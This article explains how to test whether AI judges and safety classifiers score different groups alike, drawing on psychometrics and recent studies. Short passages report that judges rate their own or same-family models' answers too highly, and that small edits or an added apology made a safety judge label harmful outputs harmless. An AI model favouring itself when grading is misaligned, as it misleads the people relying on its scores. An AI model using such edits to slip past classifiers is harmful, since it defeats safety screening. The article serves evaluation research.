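# Testing whether AI judges measure the same construct across different populations

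## What it means for a judge to measure the same thing in two populations

An AI judge is a model whose output serves as a score or a label. AI judges mark essays, grade other models' answers, supply the reward during training and flag harmful text. A judge has measurement invariance when cases that are equally good, or equally harmful, have the same chance of each score whatever group they come from. The concept comes from psychometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with tests of ability, personality and attitude. Without measurement invariance, a score of 4 may represent different levels of quality or harm in different groups.

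AI judges come in three main kinds. An LLM judge is a large language model that follows a prompt, often with a rubric, to rate a text or pick the better of two. A reward model learns from people's preferences between responses and scores new ones, and another model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless, usually by comparing a score with a cutoff. Llama Guard, for example, screens both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. These kinds overlap in practice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces the spread of LLM judges from evaluation into reward modelling, data annotation and safety filtering.

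Helpfulness, writing quality and hatefulness cannot be observed directly, as the length of a text can. Psychometricians call such a property a construct, or trait, and treat scores as evidence about it. A rubric usually splits the construct into criteria, each with its own score.

The populations being compared can be the people who write the texts, such as native and non-native speakers, or the people the texts are about. They can also be languages, dialects, groups of users who want different things from a chatbot, or AI systems. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) treats model families, architectures and training methods as groups to compare, and one of its exercises divides models at seven billion parameters, a rough split by capability.

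### The definition

The usual formal definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credited it to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh. Written for a judge, it is:

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

X is the judge's score, or set of scores if the judge rates several criteria. The vertical bar means "given". F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a case gets a particular score or lower, for every possible score. "Trait" is the case's actual level of the construct, and "group" is the population it belongs to. The left side is the distribution of scores for cases at one trait level in one group, and the right side is the distribution for all cases at that trait level. The two must match at every trait level and for every group. This means that once the trait is known, knowing the group doesn't help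 predict the score.

The equation requires the whole distribution of scores to match at each trait level, not just their average. Suppose equally good essays from two groups both average 3.5, but the scores in one group vary more. If a school admits everyone with a 4 or above, more writers from that group will get in, although their essays are no better. Meredith raised this objection about hiring and admissions, where people with the same qualifications would have different chances of selection.

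The equation can hold even if the groups have different amounts of the trait. Meredith assumes that trait and group are related, because the question is trivial otherwise. The definition applies only to the specified grouping. A test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant when each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a judge that treats English and Spanish alike may still treat two dialects of Spanish differently.

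Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the definition to language models that take human personality tests. They call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparison between populations, and also between AI models. If invariance fails, they argue, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Wu, Li and Zumbo, writing about comparisons between countries in *Practical Assessment Research & Evaluation*, argue that nobody should assume comparability without evidence, and they apply the rule to any groups of respondents.

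### A true difference or a biased judge

Suppose an LLM judge rates essays from 1 to 5 and averages 3.9 for group A and 3.4 for group B. Group A's essays may be half a point better, with the judge scoring equally good essays the same in both groups. The gap is then a true group difference, which psychometricians call impact, and a judge whose scores didn't show it would be wrong. Alternatively, the essays may be equally good while the judge takes half a point off each of group B's, which is measurement bias. Group B's essays could also be 0.2 points better, with the judge taking off 0.7.

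All of these produce exactly 3.9 and 3.4. A group's mean score depends on how the judge scores each level of quality and on how common each level is in the group. Bias changes the scoring and a true difference changes how common the levels are, so either can change the mean. Collecting more essays would make the two averages more precise but would not show how much of the gap comes from bias.

Equal average scores also don't establish that a judge measures the same thing in two populations. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) simulate a judge that grades its own answers alongside those of its competitors. It gives every answer 0.8 times its quality and adds 0.25 when the answer is its own, so two answers of quality 0.5 receive 0.65 and 0.40. They then held this bias fixed and changed only the quality of the judge's own answers. When those answers were worse than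 the competitors', the bonus offset the difference in quality and the averages looked similar. With these numbers, the averages are equal if the judge's own answers are about 0.31 worse. When its answers were better, the gap in the averages was much larger than the bias.

Separating the two explanations requires a reference measure, meaning one obtained independently of the judge, of the same trait. For real data, Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings of 5,364 answers that nine models had written to 596 prompts. Their regression accounts for each judge's general leniency and responsiveness to quality, then tests whether the judge scores its own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers too high. GPT and Claude judges also scored other models from their own family too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers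 too low. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models. A lead of 0.02 between the two strongest would have been about the size of the bias. All nine judges are old models by now, so the estimates are of little use for current ones, but the method still applies.

The conclusion depends on the quality of the reference ratings. If the judge prefers long answers and the human raters do not, that preference can appear in the regression as self-bias, or mask real self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and, in a separate check, replaced the human ratings with scores from judges of other model families. The main pattern held in both cases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the same problem and subtracts "gold" judgments from the scores a judge gives its own answers. On its own, this difference also includes any leniency the judge shows towards everyone's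 answers, so leniency needs a separate estimate.

### Why agreement with human raters does not settle the matter

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recalls an early, much-cited result that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Overall agreement can be that high even when a judge fails badly on one group. For example, if a judge agrees with people on 85% of 900 English answers but only 40% of 100 Swahili answers, its overall agreement is 80.5%.

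*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) documents a related kind of averaging in software engineering, where the groups are sets of items rather than populations. Six volunteers had rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to code. On close to half of the messages, the raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.24 and 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A single score for the judge combines those messages with others that all six volunteers rated the same. Splitting the items by how much people disagreed can also mislead. On contested summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to judge content better than human raters did, but a held-out human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage, because choosing items that people disagreed about had lowered the human baseline.

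Correlation also misses uniform shifts in scores. If the judge scored every essay in group B half a point lower, its correlation with human raters within that group would not change. Raters with equal correlations can therefore differ in strictness, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a spread of 219 points among judges on a 0–1000 essay scale. The human ratings may also contain the bias being tested for. If the raters mark down a dialect and the judge has learned to do the same, the shared error raises agreement.

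The choice of raters alone can decide the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated on the same four criteria. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, and with the crowdworkers' ratings at 0.03 to 0.07.

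Each crowdworker predicted the average of the other four with a correlation above 0.6, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why the judge's ratings didn't match theirs. A weak judge doesn't explain it either. Narayanan tried six sizes of one model family, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, and agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 while agreement with the crowd stayed near zero. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The two panels seem to have been rating different things. Which system had written a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings and about 1% in the crowd's, which varied instead with the source article. However, this is one dataset, and the experts had seen one another's scores before a second round of rating, so the procedure may account for part of the gap. Narayanan claims only that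 the panels are not interchangeable, not that the experts were right. That already makes it hard to compare populations, because agreement figures for Hindi and English usually come from different raters.

### Stability, invariance and validity

Much of the testing of LLM judges checks whether a score stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of two candidates. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first tests whether a judge is consistent across prompt variants, and compares it with human raters only if it is. That order is sensible, but stability under rewording is a different property from invariance across groups. A judge that takes half a point off every essay in a dialect may do so however the prompt is phrased, and will then look stable. Scores that vary with the prompt may also vary equally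 for everyone, in which case the judge is noisy but doesn't favour any group.

Neither property guarantees that a judge is valid, meaning that its scores reflect the intended construct. A judge that drew its scores at random would satisfy Meredith's equation, since the scores would depend on neither trait nor group. More realistically, a judge whose helpfulness scores in effect measure length would also be invariant, provided that length is related to helpfulness in the same way in both groups. Truong and Koyejo point out that a consistent bias does not average out as a test gets longer, so highly reliable scores can still be invalid. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from the scores, for a given construct and population, rather than of the instrument.

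Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the gap between stability and validity. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others changed its substance in a few words, such as by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, their verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the stylistic edits, as they should, but changed on only 31.9% of the substantive ones. Chen and colleagues compare this stability to that of a thermometer stuck at one reading. They call the stability figure "invariance", which is confusing because it compares two versions of one text, whereas Meredith's definition compares different cases from different groups. They also tested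 only one construct, chosen because small edits can change it cleanly, so the 31.9% may not apply to helpfulness or essay quality.

### Four assumptions behind LLM judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, examines why researchers came to trust LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions in commonly cited papers: that LLM judges can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. The review is qualitative and does not claim to be exhaustive. It relies on existing findings and reports no new experiments.

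The case for using LLM judges as stand-ins for human raters rests on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure is trusted because it correlates with an accepted one. Chehbouni and colleagues, who also use SummEval, doubt that human ratings deserve to be the accepted measure. SummEval's annotators used a written definition to rate fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries at once. Of three later papers that had language models judge fluency on this benchmark, one kept the definition but added a confusing remark about "disfluency", another wrote its own, and the third gave none. The scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. These differences meant that "fluency" referred to several different measurements.

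On capability, the paper cites evidence that judges apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Judges can explain their scores, but the studies of those explanations checked whether they were coherent, not whether they accurately described how the judge reached the score.

Scaling also creates a risk of inflated scores. Judges now help train the models that related judges later grade, and a judge can score a model from its own family too highly. The review also reports weaknesses in safety classifiers. In one study, small changes to harmful outputs led a safety judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology could be enough to change the label.

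Chehbouni and colleagues come closest to the question of invariance in their argument about cost, which is mostly about the people harmed, including the annotators whom judges replace and the people whom a biased judge scores. They cite one study in which judges' verdicts shifted when identity markers appeared and another that found gender bias, and they note that few studies had looked for such bias. Adding a marker to an otherwise identical text isolates the marker's effect, because the quality of the text stays fixed. But this test covers only the differences that a marker can signal, and essays by native and non-native speakers differ in many other ways.

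## Choosing the construct, the groups and the reference measure

Before collecting any scores, a tester has to write down the construct and the decision the scores will serve, because both affect what counts as bias. Suppose an LLM judge gives lower marks to essays in a regional dialect. The lower marks may reflect a true group difference if the construct is command of standard written English, but they may be biased if the construct is the quality of the argument. No statistical test can choose between these constructs, because the essays and scores are the same either way.

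Broad constructs usually need to be split into separate questions, because a single overall label can hide which part is hard to judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators answered three yes/no questions about each AI agent's work, and a case counted as good overall only if all three answers were yes. They agreed fairly well on one question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). On whether the agent had complied with a written policy, raw agreement rose from 65% to 74% in a later round, but kappa was only 0.31, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often than before, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

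The decision determines which errors matter. A school that admits everyone with a 4 or above needs the judge to treat groups alike around 4, but can tolerate some distortion around 2. The direction of the errors matters too. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from known parts, so the correct verdict on every checklist point was known. As judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark applied to its scores would let through too many answers. If the false acceptances were concentrated in one group, the overall error rate would not show it.

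Group membership should come from information that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a writer's first language as recorded at enrolment. Psychometricians compare a focal group, for which they suspect bias, with a baseline called the reference group. As far as possible, the two groups should differ only in the characteristic of interest. If the English writers had easier questions than the Swahili writers, a gap in scores could come from the questions.

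### Cases, items, raters and groups

Zhu compares AI judging to an exam in which the response is the candidate, the rubric is the test and the judge is the rater. Each essay or chatbot answer is then a case, and its group is the population it belongs to. Studies of AI systems can treat each answer as a case and the system that wrote it as the group. They can also treat each system as a case and its model family as the group, which leaves far fewer cases.

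Items are the repeated observations of each case. They can come from a rubric's criteria, different wordings of the prompt, or several judges.

| Items | What stays the same | Bias the comparison can detect | Bias it misses without a reference measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric criteria | The judge and the prompt | One criterion treats a group differently from the others | The same penalty on every criterion |
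| Prompt variants | The judge and the criterion | A penalty that appears only under some wordings | A penalty that appears under every wording |
| Several judges | The prompt and the criterion | One judge treats a group differently from the other judges | A penalty that all the judges share |

With one judge and one prompt, the data can't separate the judge's contribution from that of the cases. Zhu computed KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes/no items, and got 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones. In simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate fixed and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A difference in reliability between groups is therefore not enough to show a failure of invariance. A lower coefficient in group B may only mean that group B's essays are more alike. This is a reason to choose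 cases that cover a similar range of quality in both groups.

### Rubric criteria as items

Factor analysis, the method usually paired with rubric criteria, assumes that the criteria are related only through the trait, so among answers of equal quality, a high score for style shouldn't predict a high score for correctness. A judge breaks this assumption if its overall impression of an answer affects its score on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Scores on five criteria then give little more information than a single score. A bias in the overall impression would also shift all five scores together, as a true group difference would.

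Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. In a single response, each of four LLM judges compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlations between most pairs were still above 0.93.

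Some of that correlation is probably real. The models under comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model, to GPT-4, and a much better model tends to be better on several criteria at once. The rubric also links correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers usually score higher on each. So the 0.93 can't be read as a measure of halo alone. *LLM Judges as Raters* deals with this by measuring the halo that remains after accounting for overall quality, and comparing it with the halo of trained human raters under a matching design.

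Scoring each criterion in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does by default, may reduce shared impressions. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring everything at once didn't cause the failures. However, a stable ranking doesn't show whether the criteria became more distinct. A longer rubric would provide more items, but each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another, according to the rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

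Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the overall verdict followed from the criteria by regressing it on the five scores, allowing for curved relationships and interactions. The unexplained share of the variance was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning on and up to 90.5% with it off. This share includes both random noise and anything else that influenced the verdict. If the verdict decides the outcome, it needs its own test, because a test of the five criteria covers only part of it.

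Missing scores can also distort comparisons between groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of comparisons, and DeepSeek's failure rate ranged from 8% to 40% depending on the setting. The benchmark records these failures as "no preference". If failures were more common for one group's texts, that group's scores would move towards the middle for reasons unrelated to quality, so testers should report failure rates by group.

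### Prompt variants as items

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues use different wordings of the same prompt as items. Each judge rates every case under the original prompt and three variants: one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five words. They then fit a graded response model, a standard psychometric model for ordered ratings:

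P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the quality of the case, which all four wordings share. β_k is the quality at which the judge is as likely as not to give a rating of k or higher, and α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Each wording has its own α and its own set of β values. If α is 2 and a case lies 0.5 above the threshold for a 4, for example, the chance of a 4 or higher is 73%. A stricter wording has higher thresholds, so the case would need more quality for the same chance.

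The first phase tests whether a judge is consistent, without using human ratings. One measure is how much estimated quality varies among cases with the same rating, and how much that variation changes between prompt wordings. A coefficient of variation below 0.10 across wordings counts as stable. The other measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from estimation error, and it should be at least 0.7. High variation between wordings suggests that the judge is sensitive to the prompt, while low reliability is supposed to mean that the model is a poor judge.

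The second phase compares judges with human raters on the gap in estimated quality between the lowest-rated and highest-rated cases. It also measures how far apart the judges' and raters' distributions of estimated quality are. The aim is to distinguish a judge that uses the scale differently, which rescaling can correct, from one that measures something else.

None of the seven judges passed both consistency thresholds on every criterion. For the fluency of news summaries, variation between wordings was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. Judges of images were very sensitive to wording, with variation from 0.16 to 1.32, yet their marginal reliability was 0.80 to 0.96. In the second phase, judges' ratings of text correlated with human ratings at 0.2 to 0.5, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a difference in scale. The correlations for images were close to zero, which suggests that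 the judges and the people were assessing different things.

Zhu objects to the 0.7 threshold because marginal reliability also depends on how much the cases vary in quality. The lowest values, 0.34 to 0.53, were for a yes/no question about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have had few differences to detect. The recommended remedy, a 5-point scale, also helps less than the reported averages suggest. On the three graded criteria, average reliability for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.81 to 0.92. In the slides for their conference talk, Choi and colleagues report a rise from 0.71 to 0.92, but the 0.71 also includes two yes/no questions, while the 0.92 covers only the graded criteria.

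The more serious limit for invariance is that Choi and colleagues estimate θ entirely from one judge's ratings, though they describe it as an intrinsic property of the case. If a judge marks down a dialect under all four wordings, the penalty becomes part of θ, and the judge can still pass the first phase. Letting α and β differ by group would reveal only penalties that depend on the wording. Choi and colleagues leave such tests for future work.

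### Several judges as items

A panel of judges provides items that don't all come from one model, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 or so items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

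k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.21.

Mixing model families may not help much. In the ten-judge panel, errors were no more correlated within a family than across families, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In an invariance test, any bias that the judges share becomes part of the estimated trait and looks like a true difference between groups. Comparing the judges can therefore reveal one that treats a group differently from the rest, but it can't show that the panel as a whole is fair.

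### Expert ratings, known answers and matched pairs

All three designs therefore need a reference measure. Expert ratings are the usual choice for constructs such as helpfulness. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people rated a sample of AI-assisted work with the same rubrics as an LLM judge. The judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 and work produced with Claude models 3.56, a gap of 0.29. The human averages were 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12. The judge's gap is 0.17 larger, which may reflect a bias towards GPT models, but concluding that would require a confidence interval.

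Expert ratings need checking too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained annotators rate every answer, and a more experienced team re-rate 210 of the answers. Measured against that team's ratings, the annotators' accuracy averaged 91%. Both teams followed the same guidelines, so this check can catch careless or confused annotators but not a bias in the guidelines.

For factual questions, known answers can replace raters. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) used known answers to test whether judges' scores tracked correctness. Four small open-weight models used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the correct answer and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions. The correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt also supplied the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which widened the gap from 1.59 to 3.30 points. The share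 of correct answers rated 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%.

The wider gap partly reflects the design. The correct answer under review appears to have been the same text as the one supplied, and the rubric changed from truthfulness to consistency with the supplied answer, so the judges only had to notice that two texts matched. The 3.30 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how well they would grade a correct answer in different words. The result without a supplied answer is more worrying, since over a quarter of the correct answers received a 3 or less. Guerra and colleagues' statistical model of the judges' ratings still passed its standard convergence checks, so passing them is no evidence that the scale measures quality.

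Guerra and colleagues call these known cases anchors because they fix the two ends of the scale. They used anchor ratings made with the correct answer supplied, but the judges had rated the main set of answers without it, so the scale combines two different tasks. A tester comparing groups could repeat the check in each group. If the gap between right and wrong answers were 1.6 points in English and 0.6 in Swahili, the judge would separate them less well in Swahili, even if its average scores in the two languages were equal. Anchors have to work the same way in every group, and choosing them from the items suspected of working differently would be circular.

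Matched pairs are texts that differ only in an added marker, so they can be used to test a judge without knowing the texts' quality. The two copies should get equal scores if the marker is irrelevant to the construct. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked that condition for four kinds of marker, labelled bandwagon, authority, diversity and refinement. The markers lowered judges' scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points. Three human annotators then rated the pairs, and their average ratings of the two copies differed by no more than 0.30 points. Without the human ratings, a defender of the judge could argue that the markers were real evidence about quality.

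### When human raters share the bias

Comparing an AI judge's scores with human ratings measures the difference between the judge's bias and the raters' bias. Suppose the raters unfairly take half a point off every essay written in a certain dialect. A judge that does the same will seem unbiased, and one that takes off 0.7 points will seem to have a bias of only 0.2. A fair judge will seem to favour the dialect by half a point, and a developer who adjusts it to match the raters will introduce the bias that the test was meant to find. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater will only make the estimate of the difference more precise.

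Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, asks whether statistics can estimate how much error a reference measure shares with AI judges. In this model, a judge's score is the sum of quality, an error common to all judges, and the judge's own error. A reference measure contains quality, its own error and some amount of the common error. With at least two judges and two reference measures, the covariances among their scores are generally enough to estimate that amount. But if every reference measure contains the common error in full, no calculation can distinguish that error from quality.

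The method depends on strong assumptions, and both real panels that Sunkavalli tried, one of human raters and one of LLM judges, failed the preliminary check of those assumptions. It also can't be trusted when all the judges use the same prompt template, as they do in most panels. For now, its main lesson is that a tester should collect two reference measures that are likely to be wrong in different ways. For the dialect essays, these might be ratings from teachers who speak the dialect and ratings from teachers who don't.

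A tester can check human ratings for some biases. *Averaging Bias* (2026) concerns judgments of whether a text is faithful to its source. Strictly, every part must be faithful, but raters may accept a text that is mostly faithful. The paper proposes having an accurate LLM judge check each part separately, then combining the results both by the strict rule and by simple averaging. If the human ratings correlate at least as well with the average as with the strict result, the raters have probably accepted mostly faithful texts. This could affect group comparisons, because such raters would more readily accept a text with one false sentence in ten than a text with one in two. A group that writes longer texts would therefore get more lenient reference ratings.

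### Hiding the group from the judge

The judge should not see group labels unless it will also see them in deployment. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored the same content 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed it to the judge itself rather than to another author. The actual author made no significant difference. A tester who leaves such labels in the prompt can't tell whether a score gap between groups comes from the label or from the text.

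Guerra and colleagues found that other kinds of context also affect ratings. Their judges rated the same answers with and without seeing what other participants had said about the question. When those participants were all correct, Mistral-7B tended to raise its ratings, while Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B tended to lower them. Averaging the judges' ratings would have hidden much of this effect. Human raters also need to be shielded from context that could influence them, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* withheld both the agent's identity and every automated verdict from its annotators.

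A dialect is visible in the text even when the group label is hidden, so hiding the label removes only the part of the bias that depends on being told the group. If the deployed judge will see names or other labels, the tester should run the test both with and without them. The difference between the results is the effect of the labels.

### How many cases

*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) points out that the number of cases a test needs depends on the complexity of the model and on how much prior information the analyst supplies. The smaller group usually sets the limit. Subtle problems can also take far more data to detect than obvious ones. In Sunkavalli's simulations, one check for shared judge errors detected them 6% of the time with 500 cases, 16% with 2,000 and 99% with 10,000. Its false alarm rate was 5%, so it was almost useless with 500 cases. A tester can estimate how many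 cases are needed by running a similar simulation in advance, using the smallest bias that would change the decision.

Cases that share a question are not independent. Zhu had 180 usable answers to only 13 questions, and mistakes clustered by question. After accounting for this clustering, the plausible range for the judge's 4.7% error rate was 2.6% to 6.9%. Adding questions would have narrowed that range more than adding answers to the same questions.

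The shortage is worst when the cases are AI models. Feuer and colleagues' sets contained 10 to 12 models each. With five criteria and one trait, a basic factor model has to estimate 15 quantities in each group (five loadings, five intercepts and five error variances) from about a dozen cases. Even *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) covers only 25 models. Running each of them 15 times would give 375 observations, but runs of the same model are not independent cases. If they correlated at 0.8, the 375 observations would be equivalent to about 31 independent ones under the formula for panels of judges.

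A better option, where the question allows it, is to treat each answer as a case and the model that wrote it as the group. The tester can then use thousands of answers to check whether a judge treats two particular models alike. To check whether it treats open-weight and proprietary models alike in general, the tester still needs enough models of each kind.

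## Testing a multi-criterion judge with multi-group factor analysis

If a judge scores every text on several criteria, factor analysis can test whether each criterion reflects the trait in the same way in every group. The standard model, as Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, sets it out, is a straight line for each criterion:

score on criterion j = intercept + loading × trait + error

If a criterion has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.8, an essay one unit above zero on the trait has an expected score of 4.3. The error is whatever affects the score on this criterion and none of the others, such as random variation in the judge's answers or a strength that only this criterion covers.

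Nobody observes the trait, so the software estimates the model from the scores. If the criteria are related only through the trait, the covariance between any two of them equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait. With four criteria, four loadings have to reproduce six covariances, so the model can fail to fit the data. Four is the smallest useful number of criteria, because with three the model has as many unknowns as there are means, variances and covariances, and it fits almost any scores perfectly.

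In confirmatory factor analysis, the tester states in advance which criteria reflect which trait. In the multi-group version, the tester fits this model to all groups at once, then requires more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups and checks how much worse the fit becomes.

The trait has no natural unit or zero point, so the tester has to choose them. Testers usually give the reference group a trait mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The focal group starts with the same values by convention, which leaves each group on its own scale. The tester can estimate the focal group's variance once the loadings are equal across groups, and its mean once the intercepts are equal too. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) follows these steps for a six-item questionnaire that 9,491 boys and girls answered. With boys as the reference group, the girls' means were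 −0.18 for identity and −0.23 for self-efficacy, in units of the boys' standard deviation.

### The four levels

Configural invariance requires only that the same criteria reflect the same traits in every group. The loadings, intercepts and error variances can all differ, so it doesn't yet allow any numerical comparison between groups. If it fails, the judge's criteria cluster differently in the two populations. For example, one trait might account for all four scores on native speakers' essays, while on non-native speakers' essays the grammar and vocabulary scores reflect one trait and the argument and organisation scores reflect another. An overall score would then reflect a single trait for native speakers but mix two traits for non-native speakers.

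Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so a one-unit rise in quality raises each criterion's score by the same amount in both groups. Testers can then compare how much quality varies within each group and how strongly it relates to other things, such as later grades. If a criterion's loading is lower in the focal group, the judge's score on that criterion changes less with quality in that group.

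Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Equally good texts from different groups then have the same expected score on every criterion, so testers can compare the groups' average trait levels. If the loadings are equal but one intercept is lower in the focal group, the judge scores that group's texts lower on that criterion by a fixed amount, regardless of their quality.

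Researchers disagree about whether scalar invariance also justifies comparing ordinary average scores. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) requires strict invariance for that comparison, while *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) allows it under scalar invariance. The algebra supports allowing it, because the errors average to zero and a group's expected score therefore depends only on the intercepts, the loadings and the average trait.

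Strict invariance also requires error variances to be equal across groups. If it fails, scores scatter more widely in one group, which changes who clears a cutoff. Meredith therefore considered it essential when comparing individuals.

Sočan shows that even under strict invariance, two people with the same total score can have different expected trait levels. Every score contains some error, so the best estimate of a person's trait level lies between their score and their group's average. Suppose strict invariance holds, the trait accounts for 80% of the variance in total scores in both groups, and the focal group's mean is half a standard deviation lower. If two essays have the same total, the expected trait level for the one from the focal group is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 standard deviations lower. Differences in reliability have a similar effect. On a resilience questionnaire that met the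 scalar standard, Sočan found that equal scores below 32.8 out of 40 understated the resilience of people with more education relative to those with less, while higher scores overstated it. This doesn't make the scoring biased in Meredith's sense. Correcting for the difference in expected trait levels would require a school to mark down an essay because of its writer's group.

### One lower intercept, one lower loading

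Suppose a judge scores essays from 1 to 5 on argument, organisation, vocabulary and grammar. In the reference group, all four loadings are 0.8 and all four intercepts are 3.5. The focal group has the same parameters, except that its intercept for grammar is 2.9. Every essay in the focal group then loses 0.6 points for grammar, which lowers its average across the four criteria by 0.15. If the two groups have the same average quality, the reference group averages 3.50 and the focal group 3.35.

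The next example returns that intercept to 3.5 and lowers the grammar loading in the focal group from 0.8 to 0.4. The table gives the expected average of the four scores in each case.

| Trait level | Reference group | Focal group, grammar intercept 2.9 | Focal group, grammar loading 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| 1.5 | 4.70 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

With the lower loading, the gap between the groups is −0.1 times the trait. Weak essays from the focal group gain marks and strong ones lose them, but the two group averages are identical. A school that compared only averages would miss that its best applicants from the focal group were losing marks.

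The gap disappears at zero only because the intercepts are equal, and the tester set zero at the reference group's mean. With a different zero point, the same judge would have unequal intercepts. Testers therefore check whether the loadings are equal across groups before they compare intercepts.

Without a reference measure, the same penalty on every criterion still goes undetected. If all four intercepts were 0.4 lower in the focal group, the scalar model would fit perfectly with a focal trait mean of −0.5, because −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4.

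### How much worse the fit may get

Each added requirement makes the fit somewhat worse, if only by chance. The chi-square statistic tests whether the fit worsens more than chance would explain, but in large samples it detects even trivial differences. For the 9,491 boys and girls, requiring equal intercepts raised chi-square by 146 with four degrees of freedom, while chance alone would produce a rise above about 13 only once in 100 tests. Other measures of fit barely changed because the girls and boys differed so little on individual items.

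The most common of these measures is the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² is the model's misfit and df is its degrees of freedom, the number of ways the data could contradict it. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the criteria are unrelated. The best possible CFI is 1. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. Lower values are better. By a widely used convention, a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06 indicate good fit, while .90 and .08 are acceptable.

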